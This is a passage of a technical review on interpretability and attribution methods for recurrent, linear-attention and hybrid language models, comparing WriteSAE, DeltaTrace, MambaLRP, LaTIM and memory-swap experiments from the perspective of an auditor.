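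The main text says that the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to Appendix A, Young fitted the multiplier to the measurements by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, feature and candidate token. With so many free values, the formula can hardly get the size of a single effect wrong. It can fail only where several measurements share a multiplier, for example when the same edit is made at several sizes. A high $R^2$ then mainly means that the effect grows in proportion to the edit. This is useful to know for edits that differ in size by a factor of 30, but it is true of small enough edits in almost any neural network, including a softmax transformer. The high $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence for the formula's other factors.

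It is not entirely clear which calculation scored 0.98, because a table of settings in the paper gives a different expression for the prediction, and different edit sizes, for what seems to be the same experiment.

The fit also depended on how likely the token was. It was as good for the model's second to fifth most likely tokens as for the first, but $R^2$ was about 0.05 for the fiftieth. Young attributes the drop to effects that are not proportional to the edit. An auditor looking for rare misbehaviour would often care about tokens ranked this low, which in the email example could easily include the address of a stranger to whom the model almost sent the file.

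### What happened with single edits

Another experiment is closer to what an auditor would do because it had no fitted multiplier. In each of 2,000 trials, Young chose a target token, calculated the direction that should affect its logit, and wrote that direction into the state at one position. The formula correctly predicted whether the logit would rise or fall in 84.6 per cent of trials.

The formula was much worse at predicting the size of the changes. The pooled $R^2$ was −0.06. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.16, so even the best straight-line correction of the predictions would have explained less than 3 per cent of the variation. The typical size was about right, with a median ratio of measured to predicted change of 1.08, but the formula could hardly distinguish edits with large effects from those with small ones. Young says the size of the effect varied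 with the prompt.

The multiplier probably explains most of the gap between 0.98 and −0.06. It stands for everything the model does after the layer reads the state, and in the first test Young took it from measured effects. To get it for a new prompt, an auditor has to run the model, either forwards with the edit in place or backwards for the gradient. The forward run gives the exact effect and the gradient gives an estimate of it, so the formula adds little. Both methods also work on softmax transformers. For the email assistant, deleting each of the forty messages in turn takes forty runs, which few auditors would find impractical.

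These two figures undermine the inference from the head's output to the model's behaviour, but not the propagation rule or the exact shares of that output. An auditor should therefore not present the exact share as a measure of an effect on the final answer.

The pooled correlation may also understate how useful the formula is within one prompt. If an auditor compares the writes of two messages in the same head, and both affect the output at the same position, the same later layers process both contributions. Part of the unknown multiplier is then the same for both and cancels. Pooling trials from many prompts removes this advantage. We still don't know whether the formula ranks writes well within a prompt, and measuring that would be a more relevant test for auditing.

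Getting the sign right is sometimes enough to steer the model's text. Young wrote the calculated direction into three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write. Target tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, compared with a third of continuations without the edit. Three other groups of targets, which the model had ranked far lower, never appeared, although their ranks improved by thousands of places. Targets appeared less often overall when the edit was six times the size of the model's write than when it was three times.

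A formula that usually gets the sign right could help an auditor choose which writes to test by rerunning the model. Some of those writes will have effects too small to matter. In one test, Young deleted the write at 150 positions where a particular feature was active. The probability of the token most associated with the feature typically fell by about 11 per cent, but that token had ranked around 68,000th before the deletion. Adding the same feature at 150 positions where it was normally inactive had no significant effect.

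### A larger model and other recurrent designs

Young tried both tests beyond the small Qwen model, each time on a single head:

| Model | Feature better than deletion | $R^2$ of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 91% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% | −0.05 |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 88% | −0.07 |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | not reported |
| DeltaNet without a gate, 1.3 billion parameters | 48% | not reported |

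On Qwen3.5-4B, replacing a write with a feature was no better than deleting it, even though Young picked the 20 features that most resembled the model's writes. The autoencoder for this model reconstructed states with about a quarter of the error of the smaller model's autoencoder, so insufficient training does not seem to be the cause. Young suggests that reconstructing a whole state and matching its newest write are different aims that happen to coincide in the smaller model. If so, an autoencoder trained directly on writes might do better.

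The DeltaNet result fits this explanation. DeltaNet's few write-like features matched the model's writes with a median cosine of 0.997, but replacing the writes with them still failed. Old writes never fade without a gate, so according to Young the state mostly reflects the accumulated past, and the feature captures the average direction of the writes instead of the particular write it replaces. Features in the small Qwen model matched the writes poorly but could still replace them, so in these two models similarity to the writes was not a reliable guide to whether replacement would work.

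The drop in $R^2$ from 0.98 to −0.05 may come from a change of test rather than a difference between models. It is unclear whether Young fitted a multiplier in the tests that gave negative values. If not, those tests resemble the single-edit test on the small model, where $R^2$ was also slightly below zero, and the formula may be about equally poor at predicting sizes in all three models. Young attributes the negative values to the gate factor, which takes a different form in other architectures. That could explain the Mamba-2 result, but Qwen3.5-4B uses the same kind of layer as the smaller Qwen model.

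Steering by formula also failed on Mamba-2. The target token never appeared in 3,600 trials, although replacing writes with features had worked about as well on Mamba-2 as on the small Qwen model.

In Qwen3.5-4B, features did influence the text when Young changed many at once. Young strengthened the ten features in each head of layer 9 that were most specific to sentence boundaries. Line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2, while strengthening random features raised them to 19.0. Young chose the strength after seeing the results, but the effect stayed significant after a correction for this. A similar experiment on a head in layer 12, whose features barely distinguished names from other words, did not change how often the model wrote proper names.

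### Features that change from one training run to the next

When Young retrained the autoencoder from other random starting points, fewer than 1 per cent of the features reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The numbers of write-like and other features varied by only 4 to 12 per cent. So two auditors who trained their own autoencoders on the same head would find similar numbers of each kind of feature, but almost none of the same features. One auditor's finding that "feature 1335 made the model forward the file" would therefore mean little to the other.

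Ordinary sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, perhaps to a lesser degree. In *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), autoencoders that differed only in their random seed agreed on about a third of their features, though the two papers may count matches differently. Short training could be part of the reason. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the features kept becoming more reproducible for more than 1,000 passes, so low reconstruction error is evidently a poor sign that the features have settled. Young stopped after 20 passes, though passes over such different data are not equivalent.

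Attribution to tokens does not have this problem, because two auditors who sweep backwards through the same run get the same share for each token. They need features only to describe what a write means.

No one seems to have published a replication of WriteSAE yet. Young released the code and the trained autoencoders, and training one configuration takes about six hours on a single H100 graphics processor. A replication on Qwen3.5-4B could keep the erasure term, use a gradient to estimate the effect of the later layers, and avoid fitting anything to the measured effects. This would show how much of the error comes from the simplified recurrence and how much from treating the rest of the network as if it changed nothing.

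## The same explanation methods applied to both architectures

Young tested only recurrent layers, so the results can't show whether a softmax transformer is easier to explain. That comparison requires one explanation method that works on both architectures. DeltaTrace, the exact attribution method that Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closest. It compares a run on the original prompt with a run that masks the tokens under study.

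### Slopes between two runs

Methods that trace an output back to its inputs usually rely on slopes. The slope at a point predicts the effect of a small change, but masking a large part of a prompt is a big change. Suppose a softmax head divides its attention between two tokens. In the masked run both tokens score 0, so each has a weight of 0.50. In the original run the first token scores 2, and its weight is 0.88. The slope at that point is 0.105, which predicts that raising the score by 2 adds 0.21 to the weight, but the actual increase is 0.38. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, 0.19, which gives the right answer by construction.

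If several scores change at once, the method also needs a rule for dividing the change in each weight among them. The logarithm of a softmax weight is the token's score minus a term that all tokens share. Liang and colleagues use this to write the change in weight $a_i$ in terms of the changes in the scores $s_j$:

$$\Delta a_i=\ell_i\left(\Delta s_i-\frac{\sum_j\ell_j\,\Delta s_j}{\sum_j\ell_j}\right),\qquad \ell_i=\frac{\Delta a_i}{\Delta\log a_i}$$

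Here $\Delta$ means the original run minus the masked run, and $\ell_i$ converts a change in a weight's logarithm into a change in the weight. The fraction in the bracket is the change in the shared term. It must take this form because the weights sum to one in both runs, so their changes sum to zero. The formula holds for changes of any size.

A Gated DeltaNet layer multiplies several quantities that change together. When the gate fades the old state, for example, the change in the product has two exact descriptions:

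$$\Delta(\alpha S)=\alpha^{1}\Delta S+S^{0}\Delta\alpha=\alpha^{0}\Delta S+S^{1}\Delta\alpha$$

The superscripts 1 and 0 mark the original and the masked run. DeltaTrace follows one order through the whole sequence, repeats the calculation with the two runs swapped, and averages the results. It also assigns shares to keys, queries and gates, and passes these shares on to earlier layers.

At the bottom of the network, each token's share is the dot product of the accumulated slopes and the change in the token's first vector. The proof that these shares add up requires only that each operation divide its own change without a remainder. Softmax and the delta rule can both meet that condition, so an auditor doesn't need linear attention to get an exact attribution. The method needs two forward runs and one backward pass. For 16 prompts on Qwen3-8B, a softmax transformer, this took 11.4 seconds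 in total.

### A softmax model and a hybrid side by side

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B and on the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, using 1,243 prompts from 13 tasks. Ten of the tasks are synthetic and require the model to retrieve numbers hidden among distractors or follow a chain of variable assignments. The other three are MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and HotpotQA and MoreHopQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

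They scored the explanations in two ways. Recall is the fraction of the annotated evidence that appears among the highest-ranked tokens, within a budget of 10 to 30 per cent of the text. (For HotpotQA, it is the share of questions for which the selection includes every supporting sentence.) The RISE score comes from a deletion test, which masks the tokens in ranked order over 20 steps and tracks how fast the response loses probability. A lower score is better, because a good ranking removes what the model relies on first. These are the results for DeltaTrace on six of the tasks:

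| Task | Recall, softmax | Recall, hybrid | RISE, softmax | RISE, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve two keys | 67.2% | 71.9% | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| Retrieve eight keys | 13.6% | 14.6% | 0.429 | 0.403 |
| Retrieve eight values of one key | 25.2% | 26.4% | 0.116 | 0.221 |
| Follow a ten-step chain | 90.5% | 94.2% | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| HotpotQA | 85.4% | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.147 |
| MATH | no annotations | no annotations | 0.232 | 0.264 |

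Recall was higher on the hybrid in all 11 tasks that have annotations. RISE was worse on the hybrid in 11 of the 13 tasks, with one tie. Recall compares the ranking with what people marked as evidence, while RISE compares it with how the response changes when tokens are removed. For the email assistant, RISE is closer to what the auditor wants to know, because the model may have relied on a sentence that no annotator would have marked.

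The comparison is uncontrolled because the two models differ in size, generation and training as well as in their attention layers. The hybrid also still has softmax layers. Both models apparently scored the same stored responses from an earlier benchmark, so at least one was scoring text it had not generated. On HotpotQA, the gap is five questions out of 48 (46 against 41). RISE scores also depend on the model as well as the explanation. If a response loses probability gradually whichever tokens are removed first, even a perfect ranking gets a poor score. Comparing each result with a random ranking on the same model would help separate the model's effect from the explanation's.

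The same tables include FlashTrace, an earlier 2026 method that traces importance step by step through a long response but does not divide a measured change into shares. Its recall on HotpotQA fell from 75.0 per cent on the softmax model to 58.3 per cent on the hybrid, while DeltaTrace's rose. Over all 11 tasks, FlashTrace's recall was higher on the hybrid in six and lower in five. Which model looks easier to explain therefore depends on the method, at least when measured by recall. FlashTrace's RISE score was worse on the hybrid in all 13 tasks, which suggests that the poorer deletion results are not specific to DeltaTrace. They could still come from any of the other differences between the models.

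DeltaTrace had a better RISE score than FlashTrace on 10 of the 13 tasks with the softmax model and on 9 with the hybrid. But FlashTrace did better on both models when the task was to retrieve two, four or eight keys, so shares that add up exactly don't always give the better ranking.

### Earlier methods for Mamba

Researchers began adapting transformer explanation methods to recurrent models in 2024, mostly with the original Mamba. This state-space model works much like Mamba-2, except that different entries of its state fade at different rates. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) unrolled its recurrence into an implicit attention matrix, which has one weight for each pair of tokens. A Mamba layer has far more of these matrices than a transformer layer because each channel has its own. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels, while a comparable transformer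 has three heads. Ali and colleagues therefore averaged the matrices over channels before using them.

The researchers then applied the same three explanation methods to a Mamba image classifier and a transformer of similar size. In one test, they blacked out parts of each image, starting with those the explanation ranked as most relevant, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. In another, they started with the least relevant parts, so accuracy should stay high if the explanation is good. With the most elaborate of the three methods, the transformer's explanations scored better on both tests.

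Zimerman and colleagues reversed that result a few months later without changing either model. The first formula covered only the recurrence, and theirs also includes the convolution, the activation function and the output gate. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, as the masked share of the image grows from 10 to 90 per cent:

| Explanation | Most relevant parts removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant parts removed first (higher is better) |
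|---|---|---|
| Mamba, recurrence only | 16.6 | 39.6 |
| Mamba, with the other components | 11.4 | 51.3 |
| Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 |

Such scores do not measure how explainable an architecture is, since a better formula can move Mamba from behind the transformer to ahead of it. Ali and colleagues had already warned against reading them that way, because they suspected, for example, that Mamba might simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. When Zimerman and colleagues left the convolution out of the formula and kept everything else, the overlap between the explanation and the actual object in the image fell from 62.5 to 50.6 per cent, lower than with the recurrence alone. Leaving out the activation function made almost no difference.

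Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes the model's output score backward through the layers as "relevance", and no layer should create or destroy any. The simplest version multiplies each input by the slope of the output at that input. They found three places in Mamba where this version fails to conserve relevance:

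1. The SiLU activation adds a spurious term, because its slope differs from the factor by which it multiplies its input.
2. The recurrence adds another, because its decay, write and read parameters depend on the input.
3. The output gate multiplies two functions of the same input, which counts the relevance twice.

Their remedy is to treat the sigmoid inside SiLU, the recurrence's parameters and half of the gate's output as constants. Golden later made softmax transformers linear for a given input in a similar way. On an image classifier, the corrected method scored 4.7 in a deletion test where random rankings score about zero, compared with 2.7 for the better of two methods based on implicit attention. The simplest version was no better than random. Leaving out the correction for the recurrence lowered the score to 0.14, while leaving out either of the other two corrections still gave at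 least 4.0. So the recurrence, the supposedly linear part of Mamba, was the main source of misleading explanations, because its parameters depend on the input.

Two of the uses the researchers tried resemble an audit. In one, an explanation showed that a watermark in Chinese had influenced how the model classified a picture. In the other, they trained Mamba models to infer medical occupations from short biographies, then counted gendered words among the five most important tokens. For nurses, gendered words made up 5.8 per cent of these tokens in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-2 in an earlier study. The difference may reflect the models, their training or the explanation methods, so it isn't evidence that Mamba is less biased.

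### An exact decomposition that made little difference

In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) came closest to testing whether exactness itself improves explanations. They wanted to write each output of a Mamba layer as a sum of contributions from individual tokens. The SiLU function after the short convolution made this difficult, and Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers have the same step. The convolution adds up several tokens, and applying SiLU to that sum gives a different result from applying it to each token's contribution and then adding. If two tokens contribute 1 each, SiLU gives 1.76 for their sum, but 0.73 for each alone, which adds up to 1.46.

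Their usual method applies SiLU to each token's part separately, despite this error. It worked better than the earlier implicit attention matrices. In small Mamba-2 models trained to copy a string of 50 tokens, where the correct source of each copied token is known, the average precision of the maps was 0.86 with the new method and 0.49 with implicit attention. In German-to-English translation with a 130-million-parameter Mamba, the error rate in matching source words to translated words fell from 0.79 to 0.47.

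The maps could also help explain mistakes. When a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 had to retrieve one of several numbers from a long text and gave the wrong one, its map showed that it had not focused consistently on the right key. The implicit attention map did not show this and often highlighted misleading tokens.

Pitorro and Treviso then removed the activation function from a Mamba-2 model of the same size and continued its training. The decomposition became exact. For comparison, they gave the ordinary model extra training too:

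| Model | Decomposition error, first third of layers | Decomposition error, last third | Word-matching error | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With SiLU, extra training | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 83.6 |
| Without the activation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 83.3 |

Removing the activation reduced translation quality only slightly, but the exact maps matched words no better than the approximate ones. The test covered only one small model on one task, where the right answer depends mostly on which words correspond. Exactness might matter more where many small contributions add up, as they would in forty emails.

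### Whether transformer tools transfer

Some methods need no adapted formula because they only require activations that a researcher can read and change. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that Paulo and colleagues applied two such methods to Mamba in 2024. One was the tuned lens, which translates an intermediate layer's activations into a next-token prediction. The other was contrastive activation addition, which steers a model by adding the difference between its activations on contrasting prompts. Other researchers have reported circuits that transformers and Mamba share.

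Sunku Mohan and colleagues nevertheless call state-space models more opaque, because so much interpretability research has relied on the neurons and attention heads of transformers. They borrowed Ali and colleagues' implicit attention to weight the hidden states. To look for layers that restrict the flow of information, they used an existing method that splits a model's parameters into sparsely used parts. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, this pointed to layer 20. Multiplying selected activations there by 2 or 5 improved the model's answers, and the same procedure raised benchmark results by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models. However, the selection included 668 of the 768 candidates, so the result is better evidence about the layer than about any particular component in it.

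They also compared Mamba with GPT-2 small on factual knowledge. Disturbing the selected activations raised Mamba's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by 46 to 475 per cent on nine kinds of fact, such as capital cities. In GPT-2, a corresponding test lowered perplexity on seven of the nine and raised it by about a fifth on the other two. Mamba may store facts in fewer places, as the researchers suggest. Or the test may have missed the parts of GPT-2 that matter, because the researchers chose Mamba's activations by their sensitivity to the step size that controls its memory updates, and GPT-2 has no such quantity.

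A tool can also work on a second architecture even if the explanation it produced for the first does not hold there. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained several architectures on associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of items and must later complete one of them. Transformers and Based, a model built around linear attention, solved the task fully. Mamba and DeltaNet came close, and two older designs failed. By intervening on the models' internals, the researchers found that Transformers and Based had both learned to use induction.

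Mamba learned an attention-like form of induction on a harder, hierarchical version of the task when the researchers removed its short convolutions. Arora and colleagues conclude that models with similar accuracy can work in substantially different ways. An auditor can therefore use the same kind of intervention on a recurrent model but should not assume that the model contains a circuit known from transformers. The result for Based also shows that removing the softmax does not always change the mechanism a model learns.

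### Exact shares and real interventions

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, November 2026) directly tested whether exact shares predict the effect of changing part of a model. It studied VMamba, an image classifier built from Mamba layers. Like DeltaTrace, the method compares two runs, here one with the image and one with a reference such as random noise, and divides the difference in the predicted class's score into shares. The shares added up to that difference to within about one part in ten million.

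The method also assigns shares of the score difference to mechanisms inside the model, such as the new content that enters the state or the memory carried from one step to the next. Kakati and Puhan reset one mechanism at a time to its value in the reference run and measured how far the class score dropped. The rank correlation between the shares and these drops was 0.29 for new content and −0.11 for memory. In a test across the whole network, the method attributed 30 per cent of the score difference to memory. But when the researchers stopped the model from carrying differences forward in its state, the class score rose by an amount equal to 29 per cent of the score difference.

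Shares and effects agreed to within 0.14 per cent when the difference between the two runs was tiny. They disagreed when the changes were large, in which case mechanisms interact, and most of an auditor's questions are about large changes. The image maps were still useful for finding important pixels. In a deletion test on the smaller model, they scored 4.16, compared with 3.88 for MambaLRP and 0.01 for random rankings. With a different way of masking pixels, the maps and MambaLRP did about equally well.

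Exact attributions can also contradict one another. Kakati and Puhan changed how the method passes shares back through the recurrent state, using the decay from the reference run instead of the midpoint between the runs. The shares still added up, but the new map had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the old one. Changing the reference from a uniform average colour to black gave a correlation of 0.11. They also planted an error in their code, and the check on the total did not catch it. An auditor who reports an exact share therefore also has to report the reference and the rule for dividing joint effects.

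### A theorem about attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that part of this problem is unavoidable for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives the input features shares that add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a reference input. A method is linear if its shares for the sum of two models equal the sum of its shares for each model. This sense of "linear" is unrelated to linear attention. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two widely used methods, have both properties. For any "moderately rich" class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, such a method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

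For example, the single-input functions $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=4x-3x^2$ are both 0 at the reference input 0 and both 1 at the actual input 1, so every complete method gives the input a share of 1 in both cases. If the input rises to 1.1, $f$ rises to 1.1 and $g$ falls to 0.77. An auditor therefore can't tell from the share whether a little more of the input would raise or lower the output. With many inputs, a complete method can divide the total in different ways, but the total still depends only on the outputs at the reference and actual inputs.

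The theorem applies to questions such as how the model responds to small changes in its input, whether it relies on a spurious feature, and what a person would have to change to get a different decision. It means that completeness can't be the reason for trusting a method. DeltaTrace is complete, and since it passes slopes unchanged through additions, it seems to meet the second condition too. The theorem doesn't imply that attribution always fails, and DeltaTrace found most of the annotated evidence in several tasks.

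Linear structure would help only if it covered the whole path from the input to the behaviour being explained. If an output is a fixed linear function of an input, the input's share of the output gives the slope, and the slope predicts the effect of any change. A plain linear attention layer has this property for its values when the keys and queries stay fixed, but a complete model with gates, normalisation and MLP layers does not. A bilinear layer also lacks it, since $g$ is the kind of function such a layer computes.

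Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. They found that this can outperform many complex attribution methods. For the email assistant, that means deleting or editing message 23 and running the model again, whatever its architecture.

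## What auditors find in models that mix the two kinds of layer

Deleting message 23 and running the email assistant again shows whether the message mattered, but not how it reached the output. In a hybrid model, the message could have influenced the output through the softmax layers' KV caches, the recurrent states, or both. Auditors will often face this question. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls hybrids the leading paradigm among the best open-weight models. Two of these hybrids, Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8, have trillions of parameters.

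An auditor who wants to see what a recurrent layer held just before message 23 needs a saved copy of its state or another run of the model, because the intermediate states don't form a lasting cache (*LinearKV*, 2026). Operators who want to reuse the beginning of a prompt have the same problem, and must save checkpoints of the recurrent states along with the KV cache (*PrefixChain*, 2026).

An auditor could also use these checkpoints, but they may be incomplete. *DASC* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by storing only the parts of each state that fade slowly. By default, it fills the missing parts with zeros when it loads a checkpoint.

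### Removing layers and emptying memories

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured what each kind of layer contributes by removing it from two small hybrids. Removing Qwen3.5-0.8B's 18 linear layers raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.6 to 268,337, a factor of about 35,200. Removing its 6 softmax layers raised it to 625, a factor of 82. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, removing the Mamba-2 components multiplied perplexity by 53, and removing attention multiplied it by 3.2.

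The Qwen figures don't show that linear layers matter more than softmax layers, because there are three times as many of them and removing a layer also removed its MLP. Removing 18 layers at random did even more damage than removing the 18 linear layers, with an average perplexity of about 1.7 million. In four of the five trials that removed 6 random layers, perplexity averaged 350, somewhat lower than after removing the 6 softmax layers. The fifth trial happened to remove the model's first layer and raised the overall average to 41,154, which makes the softmax layers look comparatively dispensable.

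Benchmark scores did not distinguish the two kinds of layer. When Borobia and colleagues removed layers, average accuracy on five tests fell from 48 per cent to about 20 per cent, whether they chose the layers by type or at random. They note that they tested only models below a billion parameters, on short prompts.

Yu and colleagues left all the layers in place but erased what they had stored about the earlier text. They tested two larger hybrids, Qwen3-Next-80B and Kimi Linear, on finding one fact hidden in a long passage. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero without the KV cache, but by at most one percentage point without the recurrent states.

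Taken alone, this result might suggest that the recurrent states are unimportant, while the perplexity figures suggest the opposite, but the two come from different interventions. A layer with an empty memory can still process the question, whereas a removed layer can't. Harder tasks also gave a different result. When the researchers left out only the parts of Kimi Linear's states that they estimated would fade within 64 tokens, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 60.7 to 54.0 per cent. The same cutoff made no difference to Qwen3-Next on those problems.

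### Keeping one memory at a time

Afendulev and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can't separate the two memories, because they require a model to recall facts and maintain a way of responding at the same time. They therefore used four small tasks that each test one ability. Their method, split-prefill, has three steps:

1. Run the model over a context, such as a small dictionary or the instruction "Answer only in French".
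2. Save the KV cache and the recurrent states.
3. Give the model a question while keeping only one of the two memories and emptying the other.

All the layers process the question normally, so the test concerns only what each memory carries over from the context. These are the scores in per cent:

| Task | Qwen3.5-4B, both | State only | Cache only | Falcon-H1-3B, both | State only | Cache only |
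|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a dictionary value | 100 | 0 | 89 | 100 | 0 | 64 |
| Find an item by its position in a list | 100 | 0 | 98 | 96 | 0 | 83 |
| Answer in the requested language | 97 | 70 | 1 | 94 | 79 | 1 |
| Keep up a persona, such as a pirate | 69 | 49 | 14 | 71 | 28 | 6 |

Exact recall depended entirely on the KV cache, even for lists of just a few items. Use of the requested language depended mostly on the recurrent state, although the cache contained every word of the instruction.

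The researchers also asked the model which language it should use. With only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B named the language in English 90 per cent of the time and in the requested language 5 per cent of the time. With only the recurrent state, the figures were 10 and 95 per cent. So a model can report an instruction correctly without following it, and an auditor who asks a model about its instructions may be testing a different memory from the one that controls its behaviour. The pattern was less clear in the Falcon models. With only its recurrent state, Falcon-H1-3B named the language in the requested language 10 per cent of the time.

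A recurrent state can also produce false memories. The researchers gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether the word "sleep" had appeared. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 87 per cent of such lists, compared with 10 per cent when the missing word was unrelated to the list. With only its KV cache, it made neither mistake. The state evidently held information about the list's topic but did not reliably record which words were in it. Qwen3.5-27B gave false answers 29 per cent of the time with either memory alone.

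### Combining memories from two prompts

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that split-prefill puts the model in an unnatural situation. Both memories normally change with every token, so when one is filled and the other is empty, the model may fail because of the mismatch rather than because the filled memory lacks the information.

This objection applies less to state-swap, which combines the KV cache of one prompt with the recurrent states of another, because both memories come from complete prompts. In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, every answer combined the dictionary value from the cache's prompt with the language from the state's prompt. Falcon-H1-3B did the same in at least 99 per cent of cases. The combination is still artificial, because all of a model's layers normally process the same text. But the answers were fluent and correct in both value and language, which is hard to explain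 as a general breakdown.

The division of labour was less clean in some larger models:

| Model | Language, state only | Language, cache only | Persona, state only | Persona, cache only | Crossed answers as expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83% | 8% | 66% | 31% | 95–96% |
| Kimi Linear, 48B | 77% | 0% | 80% | 14% | 98–100% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 61% | 5% | 25% | 29% | 87–89% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 41% | 25% | 18% | 33% | 71–72% |

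In the two larger Falcon models, the KV cache preserved the persona better than the recurrent state did. An auditor therefore can't assume that a persona acts through the state in a given hybrid without repeating the test on that model.

Repeating the experiment requires care with the software. Many public implementations of hybrid models use a restored recurrent state only when they process one token at a time. If an auditor supplies the whole question at once, the software starts from an empty state without reporting an error, so the restored state seems to carry no information. Ordinary controls may miss this fault because, when the recurrent state and the KV cache come from the same prompt, the cache alone can produce the right answer. Afendulev and colleagues therefore compared the model's output scores with the restored state and with an empty one before recording any results. In one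 model, the difference was exactly zero until they supplied the question token by token, which raised it to 12.1.

### How linear layers choose what softmax layers look up

Split-prefill shows that softmax attention can find a dictionary entry without any recurrent memory of the dictionary, but not how the softmax layer selects the right entry. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies this in the Qwen3.5 models and in Granite 4.0, a family of IBM hybrids that use Mamba-2. Each prompt contained eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one of them.

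Researchers first stopped Qwen3.5-9B after each layer in turn. The model could not pick out the right value until they included layer 19, a softmax layer they call the reader. They then intervened on the linear layers in blocks of three, each block lying between one softmax layer and the next. Two blocks had distinct roles, and the researchers call the pair the Encode–Address circuit.

Without the attention output of the Encode block, the first in the network, accuracy fell to 1 per cent. But when the researchers replaced the block with a single matrix applied to each token separately, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent, so its role in this task is simple. The replacement made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

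The Address block, layers 16 to 18, comes just before the reader. The researchers ran two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger". At the last token, they replaced the Address block's output in the ginger prompt with its output from the banana prompt. The model then gave the value for "banana". This replacement redirected 97 to 99 per cent of answers across three ways of writing the prompt. Replacing the output of any other block, or of any single layer in the Address block, had no effect.

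The Address block acts mainly on the reader's query. When the researchers calculated the query as if the block were missing, the reader chose the correct entry in only about half of the prompts, but it always chose correctly when they did the same for the keys. Copying only the block's recurrent states from one prompt to the other, just before the last token, also redirected 99 per cent of answers. Those states therefore contain information about what is being requested, even if they can't supply the answer.

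### Why removing the block was misleading

When Zeng and colleagues removed the Address block's attention output, Qwen3.5-9B still answered 76 to 100 per cent of questions correctly, depending on the prompt format. In the format with 100 per cent accuracy, the reader's attention to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later softmax layers still retrieved the entry. The linear blocks in between carry a weaker signal of what the question asks for. This signal has no visible effect while the Address block is working, but it is enough for the later layers to retrieve the entry when the block's output is removed.

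Removal tests whether the model still works without a block, while a transplant tests whether the block's output can change what the model does. An auditor who relied only on removal would have ruled out the one block whose output determines the answer. With a transplant alone, the auditor might have wrongly concluded that disabling the block prevents the lookup.

The difference between the tests varied greatly across the six Qwen3.5 models:

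| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the two largest models, different blocks guide different readers, and transplanting any single block does not redirect the answer. An auditor who removed all five blocks from the 27-billion-parameter model would also see no change, and would learn what they do only by transplanting several together. Removal harmed the 35B-A3B model more, perhaps because it activates just 3 billion of its parameters for each token, but Zeng and colleagues did not investigate this.

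Auditors may be able to apply what they learn about one kind of recurrent layer to another. The researchers replaced the Address block in a one-billion-parameter Granite model with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B. They fitted matrices to translate between the two models' internal vectors but changed neither model's weights. The Granite model answered 92 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 1 per cent without any Address block. Transfer from a larger Granite model to Qwen3.5-9B worked much less well.

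### Questions that take two steps

In these dictionary tasks, the question names the entry that the model has to find. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studied questions in which the model first has to work out which entry to find. For example, if a ball belongs to Alice, and Alice is in the garden, a model asked "Where is the ball?" has to find Alice before it can find the garden.

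Researchers moved the internal vector at the last token from one story into another, choosing the stories so that the model's answer would show what the vector contained. Suppose line 14 of the first story puts Alice in the office. In the second story, Alice is in the garden, and line 14 puts Bob in the kitchen. After the vector is moved into the second story, the model should favour "office" if the vector contains a finished answer, "garden" if it contains Alice, and "kitchen" if it only points to line 14. The actual prompts had 17 facts each, many with arbitrary codes and numbers instead of names and places.

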